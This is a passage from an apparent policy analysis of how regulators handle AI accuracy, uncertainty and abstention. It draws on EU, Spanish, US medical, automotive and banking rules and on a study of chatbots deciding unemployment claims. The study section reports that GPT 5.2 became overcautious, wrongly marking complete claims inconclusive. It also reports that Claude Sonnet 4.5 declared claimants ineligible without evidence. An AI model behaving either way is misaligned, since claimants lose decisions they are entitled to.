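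Even a finished standard may not tell a provider how accurate its system has to be. The planned standard will apply to every sector, according to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a summary on an EU standards website. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the standards to explain how providers should choose, measure and document accuracy, but to leave the acceptable level to providers and, eventually, to enforcement authorities. They reason that European standards bodies usually avoid hard questions of value, and that scientists do not agree on acceptable error rates across so many fields.

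### Four choices behind one figure

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues identify four choices a provider makes before it can call a system accurate enough: which metrics to use, how to balance them, how to measure them, and what level is acceptable. Each choice is partly a judgement about which errors matter, and a buyer who sees only the final percentage can't tell how the provider made those judgements.

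Their example is an app that claims to detect melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, with 99.8% accuracy. Melanoma is so rare in the general population that a program that always answered "no melanoma" could score about as high without finding a single case. The Commission has told the standards bodies that "accuracy" in the Act means the capability to perform the intended task, so such a program should fail the legal test, but the provider still has to express that capability in numbers.

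Suppose three programs each examine 10,000 people, of whom 20 have melanoma. The first always answers no, the second flags even doubtful cases, and the third flags only clear ones.

| Program | Melanomas found | Healthy people flagged | Accuracy: share of all answers that are right | Recall: share of melanomas found | Precision: share of flagged people who have melanoma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
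| Always answers no | 0 of 20 | 0 | 99.8% | 0% | None flagged |
| Wide net | 18 of 20 | 480 | 95.2% | 90% | 3.6% |
| Clear cases only | 10 of 20 | 40 | 99.5% | 50% | 20% |

Ranking the programs by accuracy puts the useless one first and the one that finds the most cancers last, because accuracy treats a missed melanoma as no worse than a false alarm. A provider could instead count each missed melanoma as *U* false alarms. The total would then be 480 + 2*U* for the program that finds the most cancers and 40 + 10*U* for the program that flags only clear cases. These totals are equal when *U* is 55, so the program that finds the most cancers is better if missing a melanoma is more than 55 times as bad as sending a healthy person for an unnecessary examination.

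Many doctors would probably put the ratio above 55, but somebody has to choose it. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that some ethicists reject any such ratio because it assumes that a patient's death can be weighed against the efficiency of a health service. A provider that reports plain accuracy has also chosen a ratio, since it has in effect set *U* at 1.

Providers can also merge recall and precision into one score. The common F1 score, their harmonic mean, is 0.07 for the wide net and 0.29 for the program that flags only clear cases. A buyer who compared F1 scores would choose the program that misses half the cancers. Engineers can adjust the formula to favour recall, but the effect is non-linear, so it is hard for an outsider to work out how much weight recall received. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues think providers should report the metrics separately, although the Act doesn't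 explicitly require this.

The choice of test data matters just as much. The test covered 10,000 people, but the wide net's recall of 90% is based on only 20 melanomas. A standard method for small samples gives a 95% confidence interval from about 70% to 97%. The interval for overall accuracy is much narrower, at about 0.4 percentage points either way, because it is based on all 10,000 people. A provider that published only the interval for accuracy would make the test look far more conclusive than it was.

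Melanoma also looks different in different populations, so developers try to keep the proportions of men and women, ethnic groups and ages the same in the training and test data. They often match each characteristic separately but leave combinations badly represented. The test data might include enough women and enough black patients but very few black women, which would make the declared accuracy unreliable for black women. If there are several photographs of the same patient, developers may also do better to divide the data by patient than by image, since the hospital wants to know how the system will perform on new people.

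The acceptable level of accuracy depends on the program's job. A program that replaces a dermatologist's yearly check of high-risk patients should perform better than a dermatologist, according to Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues. A program that supplements ordinary visits to a general practitioner might be useful at a lower level of accuracy. Comparing programs with people raises further questions, such as whether a program should match the average doctor or the best one, and on which metric. For a new procedure, there may be no human performance to compare the program with.

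Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues conclude that no single metric or threshold could work for every high-risk system, and they want providers to document the reasons for their choices. That is a reasonable defence of the Act's open wording, but under that wording most providers will choose their own test, decide what counts as passing and certify that they have passed. If the instructions give only accuracy, a hospital may buy the worse product because its accuracy is higher. The hospital can guard against this if the instructions also give recall and precision.

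### What American device labelling contains

The FDA has gone further than the EU in specifying what a useful declaration of accuracy contains. Its draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (7 January 2025) advises manufacturers on what to submit when they seek permission to sell a medical device that uses AI. It includes a long list of information for the labelling, which in American law covers the labels on a device and its packaging and the written material that comes with it.

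The labelling should describe the test data, including where they came from, how many cases there were and how experts decided the right answers. It should also report suitable performance metrics, such as recall (which doctors call sensitivity), with a confidence interval for every estimate. Articles 13 and 15 of the AI Act do not mention confidence intervals. Such labelling would show a hospital that the wide net's recall could be anywhere from 70% to 97%.

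The FDA also wants the labelling to show how performance varies across hospitals, types of equipment and important groups of patients. Manufacturers should disclose all known limitations, even minor ones. For example, when the software suggests a rare form of a disease, a doctor may want to know that the training data contained only a few patients with it.

Some devices let the hospital choose an operating point, which is a setting that trades missed cases against false alarms. The labelling should report performance at each setting. A program that flags many possible cases and one that flags only clear cases could easily be the same model at two operating points. If the labelling showed both, the hospital could choose how many false alarms to accept to find another cancer. Supporters of declared accuracy want the manufacturer to measure the errors and the professionals to decide which ones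 they can tolerate.

The advice on individual outputs is more general. The labelling should explain what an output means and how the manufacturer intends people to use it. The confidence intervals describe only the average, not a particular patient's result. The draft encourages manufacturers to show important information on the screen when users need it, which could include an uncertainty estimate. A few devices withhold doubtful results.

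The FDA's draft guidance suggests, but does not require, that manufacturers add a model card, a short summary of what a model does, how the developer tested it and where it performs poorly. The draft includes an example. Its advice on plain language applies to everyone who uses the device, which can include doctors, patients and carers. A patient would therefore get the labelling for a home monitor, but probably not for the hospital software that processes their scan.

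The draft is not binding, and the FDA says that "should" in its guidance means a recommendation. But federal regulations do require labelling to give adequate directions for use, and the FDA presents clear information about a model's performance as one way to comply. A manufacturer that needs the agency's permission also has a good reason to follow its advice.

The FDA does not appear to have finalised the draft by mid-2026. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), a briefing for Congress dated 10 June, describes final guidance on planned changes to AI devices and on cybersecurity but mentions no final version of this document. It counts about 1,450 FDA-authorised AI devices, mostly in radiology, cardiology and neurology, none of which appeared to use generative AI. The draft's metrics suit software that looks for a particular disease in a scan,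 because experts can check whether each answer is right. A manufacturer would find it much harder to state the sensitivity of a chatbot that answers any medical question in free text.

### Medical software without FDA labelling

American law exempts clinical decision support software, which gives recommendations to health professionals, from the FDA's labelling rules if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals, must work with medical information, must support a professional's decisions, and must let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations. Software that reads scans fails the first condition, so it remains a regulated device.

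On 6 January 2026 the FDA relaxed its reading of these conditions. *FDA loosens the reins*, a law firm's analysis, explains that the previous guidance, from 2022, denied the exemption to software that produced a risk score or a probability, or that gave one recommendation where the FDA expected a list of options. The new guidance drops the restriction on risk scores and gives an example of one that the FDA will leave alone. The FDA also will not enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate. The software must still meet the other conditions, and its inputs must have an established connection with the recommendation.

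The change could lead developers to show doctors more probabilities for individual patients but publish less about how accurate those probabilities are. Under the 2022 guidance, showing a probability could bring a product under device regulation, so developers had a reason to hide it. They can now show one more freely, but a developer that avoids device regulation also avoids the labelling rules. A doctor might see that a patient has a 15% risk of heart disease without any published record of how many patients with that score went on to develop it. The doctor must still be able to review the basis for the recommendation, but an explanation of which facts produced a score does not show how accurate such scores are.

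A separate federal rule, HTI-1, covered some of this software. The US health department issued it in December 2023 for developers seeking federal certification of their electronic health records systems. Developers that supplied a predictive tool with their system had to let users see a form of model card describing the tool's purpose, its data, and how valid and fair its predictions had proved in testing. HTI-1 required disclosure without setting a minimum accuracy, as supporters of declared accuracy favour. In December 2025 the department proposed removing the model card requirement as part of a deregulation package called HTI-5.

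Without that requirement, a large hospital could still demand the same figures in its contract with the developer. A small clinic would have less power to insist, and may have no one on staff who knows which figures to ask for. The department's proposal and the FDA's new guidance both reduce what developers must publish about software that advises doctors. The Congressional Research Service describes the FDA's recent approach as "somewhat deregulatory".

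### Spain's guideline on uncertainty

Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), published a guideline on accuracy to help providers prepare for Article 15 of the EU AI Act. The guideline, last revised on 10 December 2025, came out of a pilot in which companies worked through the Act's requirements with the authorities.

Much of the guideline explains how to choose and monitor metrics. One example is software that separates genuine complaints from false ones, where a mistake could cause officials to mishandle a genuine complaint. The example's imaginary provider chooses the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that the software scores a randomly chosen case of the kind it is looking for higher than a randomly chosen case of the other kind. A result of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means the software does no better than chance.

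This metric measures only ranking, so halving the software's confidence in every complaint, for instance from 80% to 40%, would not change the result. A provider could therefore declare an excellent result for software whose confidence scores are badly wrong.

AESIA deals with confidence separately. It says that a provider must document the model's uncertainty, which it describes as confidence in the model's results, but that a system can attach a percentage to each result to show how certain it is. A provider could therefore follow the guideline by recording in its technical file how reliable the model's confidence is, without showing a percentage to the person who reads the output.

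Under the guideline, a provider that cannot guarantee the minimum accuracy it has established must also supply a way to notify a person that the system needs human supervision. This goes beyond Article 15, which does not mention such a notification. AESIA does not make clear what should trigger the notification. The wording most naturally describes a system whose overall performance has dropped, perhaps because the cases it receives have changed since testing. A provider could also read it as covering a single doubtful case, which would make the notice an uncertainty flag.

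AESIA also wants users to have an interface that shows the system's accuracy and lets them report problems. A deployer could then find out if a system that was right 90% of the time in the provider's tests is now right only 80% of the time, which the declared figure alone would not show.

The guideline is not legally binding, so a provider can ignore it without breaking the AI Act. It describes itself as practical advice that neither replaces nor develops the law. AESIA planned to update it after the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus. The December 2025 version still refers readers to prEN 18229-2 as the future accuracy standard.

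### Uncertainty estimates as a condition of deployment

*The Dilemma of Uncertainty Estimation for General Purpose AI* (Valdenegro-Toro and Stoykova, 2024) goes further than AESIA. It argues that developers should have to build uncertainty estimation into general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, before deployment. Users would see a confidence estimate with the output.

They object to declared accuracy mainly because an overall figure doesn't show where the errors fall. Facial recognition systems, for example, have been less accurate for people with darker skin, who were under-represented in the training data. An uncertainty estimate for each identification could direct a person to the doubtful ones. *Ophthalmology as a Lens for Trustworthy GenAI in Europe* (2025), a position paper on eye medicine, also argues that calibrated confidence estimates could help providers meet the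 EU's demands for transparency and reliability.

Valdenegro-Toro and Stoykova find a use for uncertainty estimates under each of Articles 9 to 15 of the Act. Under the article on record-keeping, a provider could log the model's confidence for investigators to examine later. Under the article on human oversight, the person in charge could treat low confidence as a sign that an output is wrong. These examples show that estimates would help a provider comply with the Act, but not that the Act already requires them, so the EU would have to amend the law or put the requirement into a standard. Valdenegro-Toro and Stoykova also concede that no method guarantees good estimates and that a model can be highly confident in a wrong answer.

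The proposal has a cost in computing power, which depends on how the developer produces the estimate. In an ensemble, engineers train the same network *M* times from different random starting points, typically five times. The copies then answer the same question. The average of their answers, *μ*, is the output, and the variance measures the uncertainty:

*σ*² = (1/*M*) × Σ(*yᵢ* − *μ*)²

Here *yᵢ* is the answer from copy *i*. Suppose five copies of a scan-reading model give the probability of a tumour as 0.68, 0.69, 0.70, 0.71 and 0.72. The average is 0.70 and the variance is 0.0002. For another scan they give 0.40, 0.55, 0.70, 0.90 and 0.95. The average is again 0.70, but the variance is 0.043, more than 200 times as large. A doctor who saw only the averages would treat the two scans alike, although the copies' answers differ widely for the second.

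Monte Carlo dropout, which takes less computation to train, uses one network and randomly switches off parts of it on each run. The system answers the same question 10 to 50 times and measures how much the answers vary. Some other methods add only about 10% to the computation but work for a narrower range of tasks.

Extra training to estimate uncertainty could change a model's legal status. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic calculations). Providers of these models have additional duties to test them and reduce their risks. If one copy of a model takes 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, five copies take 1.5 × 10²⁵, which is above the threshold. A developer that added uncertainty estimates to make its model safer could then face more regulation than a competitor that didn't. Valdenegro-Toro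 and Stoykova ask whether regulators should exclude this extra computation from the total.

A developer whose model is just below the threshold would face this dilemma if it wanted to train an ensemble, but few others would. A model already above the threshold would not change category. Monte Carlo dropout adds computation mostly when the model answers questions, and the threshold counts only the computation used in training. Developers could also ask a finished model to state its confidence, which needs no extra training, although Valdenegro-Toro and Stoykova cite research in which large models were about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones.

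The cost of running the system would affect more providers than the threshold would. A service that answers every question ten times to see how much the answers vary needs roughly ten times the computing power. A hospital might accept that for a few hundred scans a day, but the provider of a free chatbot with millions of users probably would not. A law requiring an uncertainty estimate for every output would have to allow cheaper methods or apply only where an error could do serious harm.

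## The case for a duty to abstain or hand over

An uncertainty estimate prevents an error only if the reader understands it, has time to check the answer and knows how. Someone asking a chatbot about a debt may meet none of these conditions. The provider is better placed to act, because it can test the system on thousands of cases and make it withhold doubtful answers from every user, so that nobody relies on them by mistake.

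The person harmed by an AI system's error may never see its output. *Learning When Not to Decide* (Afane, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford study of unemployment benefit claims, describes Michigan's automated benefits system, which falsely accused more than 20,000 residents of fraud in 2015. Its designers had given it no way to detect when it lacked evidence. Many residents lost wages or tax refunds before the errors were discovered. Showing officials a confidence figure would have helped these residents only if an official had acted on it.

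Afane and colleagues argue that when a file lacks a fact the decision depends on, abstention is a matter of legal procedure as well as statistics. The right response is to find that fact. If the system stops and names what is missing, the official knows where to start looking, whereas a confident but wrong answer gives the official no reason to look.

Developers may not build such stops voluntarily. Kalai and colleagues found that most public tests reward models for guessing. Sandra Wachter, an Oxford professor, argues that current incentives lead companies to limit their liability and maximise profit rather than make their models more truthful (University of Oxford, 2024).

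### Eye screening that refuses poor images

Diabetes can damage the retina and eventually cause blindness, but treatment works best if doctors find the damage early. The program IDx-DR looks for this damage, called diabetic retinopathy, in photographs taken at primary care clinics. It was the first AI system in any field of medicine that the FDA authorised to make a diagnosis without a clinician also interpreting the image.

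An operator at the clinic photographs each eye twice. Before attempting a diagnosis, the software checks the four images for focus, colour balance and exposure, and for whether they show the right part of the retina. If the images fail, it reports whether the problem is the field of view or the image quality, and the operator tries again. After three failed attempts, the operator widens the patient's pupils with eyedrops and can try three more times. If the images still fail, the software reports "insufficient image quality" and gives no diagnosis.

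Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, tested this procedure on 900 people with diabetes at ten American clinics. IDx, which makes the software, paid for the trial. Expert photographers took more detailed images of the same patients, and a specialist centre in Wisconsin graded those images and was able to establish the correct diagnosis for 852 patients.

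| Software's output | Patients with more than mild disease | Other patients | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis | 173 | 556 | 729 |
| Wrong diagnosis | 25 | 65 | 90 |
| Insufficient image quality | 10 | 23 | 33 |
| Total | 208 | 644 | 852 |

The trial reported three main figures. Sensitivity, or recall, was 87.2%. Specificity, the share of patients with no more than mild disease whom the software cleared, was 90.7%. Both differ slightly from the raw counts because the investigators used a statistical model, which also corrected specificity for the extra high-risk patients they had recruited. "Imageability", the trial's term for coverage, was 96.1%, meaning that 819 of 852 patients got a result.

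A buyer needs the coverage figure because the software's sensitivity leaves out the ten diseased patients whose images it rejected. If a clinic refers everyone with a rejected image to an eye doctor, 183 of the 208 diseased patients (88%) reach one, compared with 173 (83%) if it sends them home. Referring all 33 patients with rejected images also adds 23 unnecessary appointments to the 65 caused by false alarms. *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* (2026), which compared the software with an ophthalmologist's examination, found that every sensitivity and specificity figure fell when the analysis included patients with missing or unusable images.

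Coverage was high partly because a first refusal led to another attempt. Only 64.7% of patients had usable images the first time, and 23.6% needed eyedrops. If the software had stopped after one attempt, more than a third of patients would have left without a result. A duty to abstain could therefore reduce coverage much less if it also required the system to request better information first.

The check measures image quality, but not how likely the diagnosis is to be wrong. The system still gives a yes or no for a borderline case if the photograph is sharp. All 90 wrong diagnoses came from images that had passed the check.

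The FDA's rule for this kind of software (section 886.1100 in eCFR's *Subpart B—Diagnostic Devices*, 2026) is also less demanding than the example suggests. Manufacturers must test the software under realistic conditions and measure its sensitivity, its specificity, and how often its positive and negative results are right, with a confidence interval for each figure. They must also measure how much performance varies with the operator and the camera, provide training in taking good images, and test whether the training works. The labelling must explain how to obtain good images and warn about anything that could spoil them.

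No clause requires a device to refuse a poor image, calculate a confidence score or give a result to a minimum share of patients. A manufacturer must document how it deals with component failures that could produce incorrect reports, and a quality check is one way to do that. But the company chose to design IDx-DR to stop, and the FDA accepted that design after a trial. To succeed, the trial had to show a minimum sensitivity and specificity, but not a minimum share of patients who received a result. IDx-DR is therefore good evidence that a medical device can abstain and remain useful, but weaker evidence that regulators know how to write a duty to abstain.

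### Handing a car back to its driver

Car regulators have written such a duty. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer, brake and accelerate on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate oncoming traffic. While the system is driving, the driver can use the car's screen for other things. The regulation took effect in January 2021 with a speed limit of 60 km/h for these systems, and the version in force from January 2023 raised it to 130 km/h. The United Nations lists 57 parties to the regulation.

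The driver can switch the system on only if the car has passed a self-check, the road and weather are suitable, and the driver is belted in and available to take over. If any of these conditions is no longer met, the car must normally ask the driver to take control, which the regulation calls a transition demand.

| What happens | When the car must ask the driver to take over |
|---|---|
| An event known in advance, such as the motorway exit | Early enough to stop before the event if the driver does not respond |
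| An unexpected event, such as roadworks, bad weather or missing lane markings | As soon as the car detects it |
| A failure that prevents the system from meeting the regulation | As soon as the car detects it |
| The driver leaves the seat | After more than one second |
| The driver unbuckles the seat belt | At once |
| The driver no longer seems available | After a warning that lasts at most 15 seconds |

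The car checks that the driver is available by looking for signs such as blinking, head movements or use of the controls. It must have detected at least two of these in the previous 30 seconds. The car therefore monitors its fallback, the driver, throughout the journey and signals for help before the driver falls asleep, or soon after. A benefits agency that hands doubtful claims to its staff could similarly check that someone has time to read them.

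The request to take over must include a visual signal and either a sound or a vibration. The car switches off any entertainment on its built-in screen. Within four seconds, it must intensify the warning and, if it is moving, add a physical signal such as vibration. It keeps driving in the meantime. The driver can take over by holding the steering wheel while looking at the road or the mirrors, and the car must confirm that the driver is doing both.

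If the driver does not respond, the car begins a "minimum risk manoeuvre". It must normally wait at least ten seconds after the request, but it can start immediately after a severe failure. It turns on its hazard lights and slows to a standstill, aiming to brake no harder than 4 metres per second squared. It must stop wherever the risk is lowest, which may be the hard shoulder or its own lane. The system then switches off, and the driver cannot use it again until they restart the engine.

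A car travelling at 130 km/h covers about 36 metres a second. If it kept that speed for the ten seconds and then braked at 4 metres per second squared, it would travel about 360 metres before braking and another 160 before stopping. A system whose sensors reach only 200 metres ahead therefore has to get the location of a motorway exit from a map, because waiting until the exit came into view would leave too little time for the driver to take over.

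Because stopping on a motorway is dangerous, the regulation lets a manufacturer offer speeds above 60 km/h only if the car can change lanes during the manoeuvre to reach a safer place. A system with a better fallback may therefore do more alone. Legislators could apply the same principle elsewhere, for example by letting screening software work without a doctor only in clinics that can arrange a prompt appointment for anyone whose images it declines to assess.

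An AI system can't hand over to a driver in a car that has none. In June 2026 a UN forum approved rules for systems that do all the driving, including in cars without conventional controls. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), these systems must drive at least as well as a competent human, and manufacturers must keep monitoring and reporting their performance on the road. The regulation can't take effect before late January 2027, because a treaty notice dated 30 July gave countries six months to object (United Nations, 2026). It will fail if more than a fifth of them do. The UN News article had said the rules were expected to take effect in about a month. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement 5 to the 01 series of amendments* (2026) describes a plan to exempt lane keeping systems from Regulation No. 157 once they have approval under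 the new rules.

### Conditions and confidence scores

None of the triggers in Regulation No. 157 depends on the software's confidence. The car must ask the driver to take over when the lane markings disappear, even if the software estimates the lane's path with high confidence. Similarly, IDx-DR rejects a blurred photograph whatever diagnosis it would have given.

A regulator can test a trigger based on conditions without access to the software, for example by unbuckling a seat belt and seeing whether the car responds. The trigger also works when the system is overconfident, which is when a threshold based on the system's own confidence would fail. It's also harder to manipulate than a model's uncertainty, which Rabanser shows a provider can distort to refuse service to people. Legislators also don't have to choose a percentage as the confidence threshold.

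The disadvantage is that somebody has to list the conditions, and the list may be incomplete. Regulation No. 157 partly solves this by requiring the system to recognise every situation in which the driver needs to take over, and the manufacturer to declare the types of situation. That wording covers hazards the drafters did not think of, but an inspector can't test for all of them.

Even when a rule specifies the conditions for handing over, the system must still handle uncertainty internally. Software that looks for missing lane markings has to interpret camera images and can misread them. Its engineers may well use a confidence threshold to decide when markings are missing. But the regulator judges whether the car requested a handover in time and leaves the threshold to the engineers.

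The problem is harder for a general-purpose chatbot, because it answers questions on almost any subject and no short list could cover them all. A rule could depend on the topic, as DeepSeek's extra banner in Italy does. A stricter rule could require a chatbot to refuse questions about law, medicine or finance, but the chatbot would then withhold every right answer on those subjects along with the wrong ones.

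A better condition might be the absence of a source. A rule could bar a chatbot from accusing a named person of misconduct unless it has retrieved a document that supports the accusation. This would have blocked the harassment scandals that Meta's chatbot invented and covered Google's summaries in the Munich case. The rule would not catch errors in the source itself, and the software could misjudge whether a document supports a claim.

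A chatbot could also stop when the user has left out a fact that the answer depends on, such as a child's weight in a question about a medicine dose. This condition is easiest to apply where an official body has already listed the facts a decision requires.

### Unemployment claims with missing facts

Unemployment benefits are such a case, because agencies train their staff with guides that list the facts each decision needs. Afane and colleagues worked with Colorado's labour department, which gave them its confidential guide, and wrote 250 questions about eligibility and the rules behind it. The system received every fact needed for a decision in 111 of them. They withheld one to four critical facts from the other 139, so the right response was to say that the case was inconclusive.

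In one case, a worker quit within a week of a pay cut from $35 to $25 an hour, when the usual local rate was $32 to $38. The worker may qualify if the cut was unreasonable and they objected to it, but the description does not mention an objection. Whether the cut was unreasonable may also depend on whether the employer cut everyone's pay or only this worker's.

Afane and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3, GPT 5.2 and NotebookLM, Google's tool for answering questions about uploaded documents. All four received the same statutes and official guidance. The researchers first used a short prompt, then gave three of the systems detailed instructions that told them to answer "inconclusive" when critical facts were missing and to name those facts.

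| System | Short prompt: complete cases right | Short prompt: incomplete cases recognised | Detailed instructions: complete cases right | Detailed instructions: incomplete cases recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | 8% | 90% | 44% |
| Gemini 3 | 90% | 15% | 88% | 65% |
| GPT 5.2 | 85% | 30% | 68% | 90% |
| NotebookLM | 90% | 8% | Not reported | Not reported |

With the short prompt, the systems recognised an average of only 15% of the incomplete cases. They did better when more facts were missing. GPT 5.2, for example, recognised 70% of the cases that lacked four facts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declared the claimant ineligible in 94 of the 139 incomplete cases, although none of them contained a disqualifying fact. In a real agency, those claimants could have lost their income because nobody had asked them for the missing information.

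The short prompt probably makes the systems look worse than they are, because it asked for a "clear determination" without mentioning that "inconclusive" was an acceptable answer. But an official in a hurry might easily write a similar prompt, and the detailed instructions did not fully solve the problem. They raised GPT 5.2's score on incomplete cases from 30% to 90%, but its score on complete cases fell from 85% to 68% because it became too cautious. Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed accurate on complete cases but still missed more than half of the gaps.

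The researchers then built a procedure called SPEC, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and uses three agents, each a separate call to the model. The first reads the guide and lists the facts that the decision requires, without assessing the claim. The second compares the list with the case and marks each item as satisfied or unaddressed. The third reviews their work and can overrule the second. The system decides the claim only if the third agent finds no critical gap. Otherwise, it answers "inconclusive" and says what is missing.

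SPEC was right on 89% of both the complete and the incomplete cases. The separate review mattered most. When the researchers merged it with the second agent's work, the share of incomplete cases that the system recognised fell to 70%. A model that answered 8% of incomplete cases correctly with a short prompt could therefore answer 89% correctly when the procedure made it check for gaps before deciding. If a legislature required such a check, developers could build it, though each claim would take more computation.

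If more claims were incomplete than in the test, SPEC's lead would grow over the systems with the short prompt but shrink over GPT 5.2 with detailed instructions. Afane and colleagues cite research in which human officials sought more facts in 87% of claims, and they suggest that SPEC's lead over other methods would grow in practice. If 87% of claims really lacked a critical fact, GPT 5.2 with detailed instructions would be right on about 87% of all claims, against 89% for SPEC, compared with 80% and 89% in the test. An agency with mostly incomplete files might get nearly the same accuracy from a good prompt, although GPT 5.2 would still mishandle about a third of the claims that were ready for a decision.

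Real files are also messier than the test cases. Afane and colleagues removed facts to make cases incomplete, but a real employer and worker may give conflicting accounts, or describe an event too vaguely for anyone to tell whether it meets the legal standard. SPEC is instructed to treat a direct conflict over a decisive fact as a gap, but the researchers have not tested it on actual claims.

Afane and colleagues distinguish this kind of check from calibration, because SPEC first checks whether it has enough information to answer. A regulator could test that ability by removing a necessary fact from a file and seeing whether the system stops. But outside inspectors would need the list of necessary facts, and Colorado's guide is not public. An agency that wanted to adopt this kind of rule would have a strong reason to publish its guidance.

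### A legal duty to tell the truth

Most questions people ask a chatbot have no official checklist. *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2024) proposes a broader legal duty that would not need one. Providers of language models would have to reduce "careless speech", meaning plausible, helpful and confident answers that contain factual errors, misleading references or biased information.

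Wachter and colleagues are mainly concerned about the cumulative damage to science, education and the shared knowledge of a democracy. A wrong date in a school essay may do the pupil almost no harm. A provider that considered only the pupil would therefore set a low threshold, under the scoring rule that links the threshold to the harm of an error, and let the model guess. If millions of small errors together degrade public knowledge, as Wachter and colleagues fear, the threshold should be higher than either the pupil or the provider would choose. This is a reason for a legal duty even where users are content with the answers.

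The proposal treats false confidence as part of the harm, so a provider could try to meet the duty by making its model decline doubtful questions or express doubt in its answers. The University of Oxford's statement also mentions building fact-checking and confidence scores into outputs. A general warning under the text box would do much less, because the answers would sound as confident as before.

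A court would struggle to enforce the duty without a measurable standard. Every language model makes some mistakes, so one false answer could not prove a breach, and a judge would need to know how many errors are too many and on which questions. The law would also have to set some expectation for how many questions a model should answer, so that a provider could not comply by having it refuse every difficult one.

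People also disagree about what is true, and a government could abuse the power to decide. Wachter and colleagues want providers to align their models with truth through open, democratic processes. A vote can settle which sources a chatbot should consult or how cautious it should be about medicine, but not whether a medicine works. In the United States, the duty would probably face a stronger First Amendment challenge than New York's notice did, because it would regulate the content of the answers. A narrower duty, such as stopping when a cited document does not exist, would avoid most disputes about truth and be much easier for a court to apply.

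## The case against a specific mandate, and the example of bank rules

Opponents of a specific mandate think most detailed rules about uncertainty would work badly outside the use they were written for, because uses differ so much in the harm an error causes, the time available and the quality of the fallback. A rule that stops a chatbot from citing nonexistent documents, for example, would do nothing for software that prices bonds. Opponents would hold firms to general duties, such as running a bank safely or taking reasonable care of patients, and let supervisors, courts and customers judge the results.

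The confidence level below which a model should abstain depends on how much harm an error would do, so a single percentage could not suit every model in a bank. The bank can tolerate frequent mistakes from a model that selects which customers receive a leaflet, but not from one that estimates how much the bank could lose in a recession. The bank probably also understands the harm from each error better than a legislature does. Hochul objected to New York's notice bill on similar grounds.

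Industry groups add that the necessary supervision already exists. In comments to the White House science office, the Consumer Bankers Association (CBA, 2025) asked for "tactical, common-sense enhancements" to current policy instead of an overhaul. It wanted regulators to clarify how their guidance on statistical models applies to AI.

That guidance is the most developed example of the general approach. Banks have used models for decades to approve loans, value investments and predict losses, and government examiners inspect how banks manage the models' errors.

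### The 2011 guidance on models

In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on model risk known as SR 11-7. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in the trade newspaper American Banker, traces the guidance to the 2008 financial crisis. Before the crisis, banks relied on models that underestimated how closely losses would move together in a severe downturn, and too few people challenged the results.

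The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) defines model risk as the potential for harm from decisions that rely on incorrect or misused outputs. The regulators expected banks to understand how uncertain their models were and to show that they accounted for that uncertainty, but let them choose how to do so.

If a model predicts $40 million in losses on a group of loans, the bank could report a range, such as $30 million to $60 million. The regulators suggested reporting ranges as a way to avoid "spurious precision". The bank could use more pessimistic assumptions in the model, raise the final estimate, give the estimate less weight, or use it only alongside other methods. It could also hold extra capital, which is shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything.

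The regulators also warned that picking a number near the top of the range of possible losses may not be cautious if the bank has misjudged the whole range. An assumption that was cautious last year may not be cautious now. Too much caution can lead managers to discount the model's results and can become an excuse for not improving the model. A bank that called its estimates conservative therefore had to define and measure the conservatism, and explain it to the people who used the estimates.

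The guidance relied most heavily on "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by informed people who have a reason to look for a model's faults, the skill to find them and the authority to get the model changed. The regulators did not think a model's ordinary users could do this alone, because users are less likely to question a result that benefits them. For example, a trader whose bonus depends on the value of an investment has little reason to complain that the model overvalues it.

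For the same reason, the people who validated a model generally had to be independent of those who built or used it. If they found significant defects, the bank was supposed to stop using the model or tightly restrict it until the defects were fixed, and to reject the model if they couldn't be. If a bank had too little data to validate a model before using it, it had to tell users and senior managers, and reduce the risk in other ways.

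A hospital could adopt much of the 2011 bank guidance without requiring its software to produce confidence scores. Effective challenge requires a competent person with no stake in the product, and it can expose a model that gives wrong answers with high confidence. But it assesses the model as a whole, so a bank could follow all of the guidance and still give a loan officer a score with no sign that the applicant's case was unusually doubtful.

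### What the 2026 replacement left out

On 17 April 2026 the two regulators and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) tells banks to concentrate on the models that matter most. A model's materiality depends on how much business relies on it (its exposure) and on its purpose. A model that helps a bank meet a regulatory requirement usually deserves more attention than one that doesn't. If a bank considers a model immaterial, it may only need to keep a record of it, monitor its performance and watch for changes that would make it material.

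The new guidance is much shorter than the old, and the regulators removed most of what they had written about uncertainty.

| Subject | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| What makes a model risky | Complexity, uncertain inputs and assumptions, wide use, large potential impact | Complexity, the number and importance of assumptions, data problems, and materiality |
| Showing that the bank accounts for uncertainty | An important outcome of good model management | No equivalent |
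| Ranges instead of single estimates | A useful way to signal uncertainty | No equivalent |
| Conservative adjustments | Can be prudent, if the bank defines, measures and explains them | No mention of conservatism; an "overlay", or adjustment to the output, may help when a model stops performing as expected |
| Extra capital for model risk | One option | No equivalent |
| Limitations | Decision-makers need to understand them, and reports should include them | Effective use depends on understanding them, and users benefit from communicating them |
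| Using a model before validation | Tell users and senior managers; add other controls | Pay more attention to limitations; inform "relevant stakeholders"; choose suitable controls |
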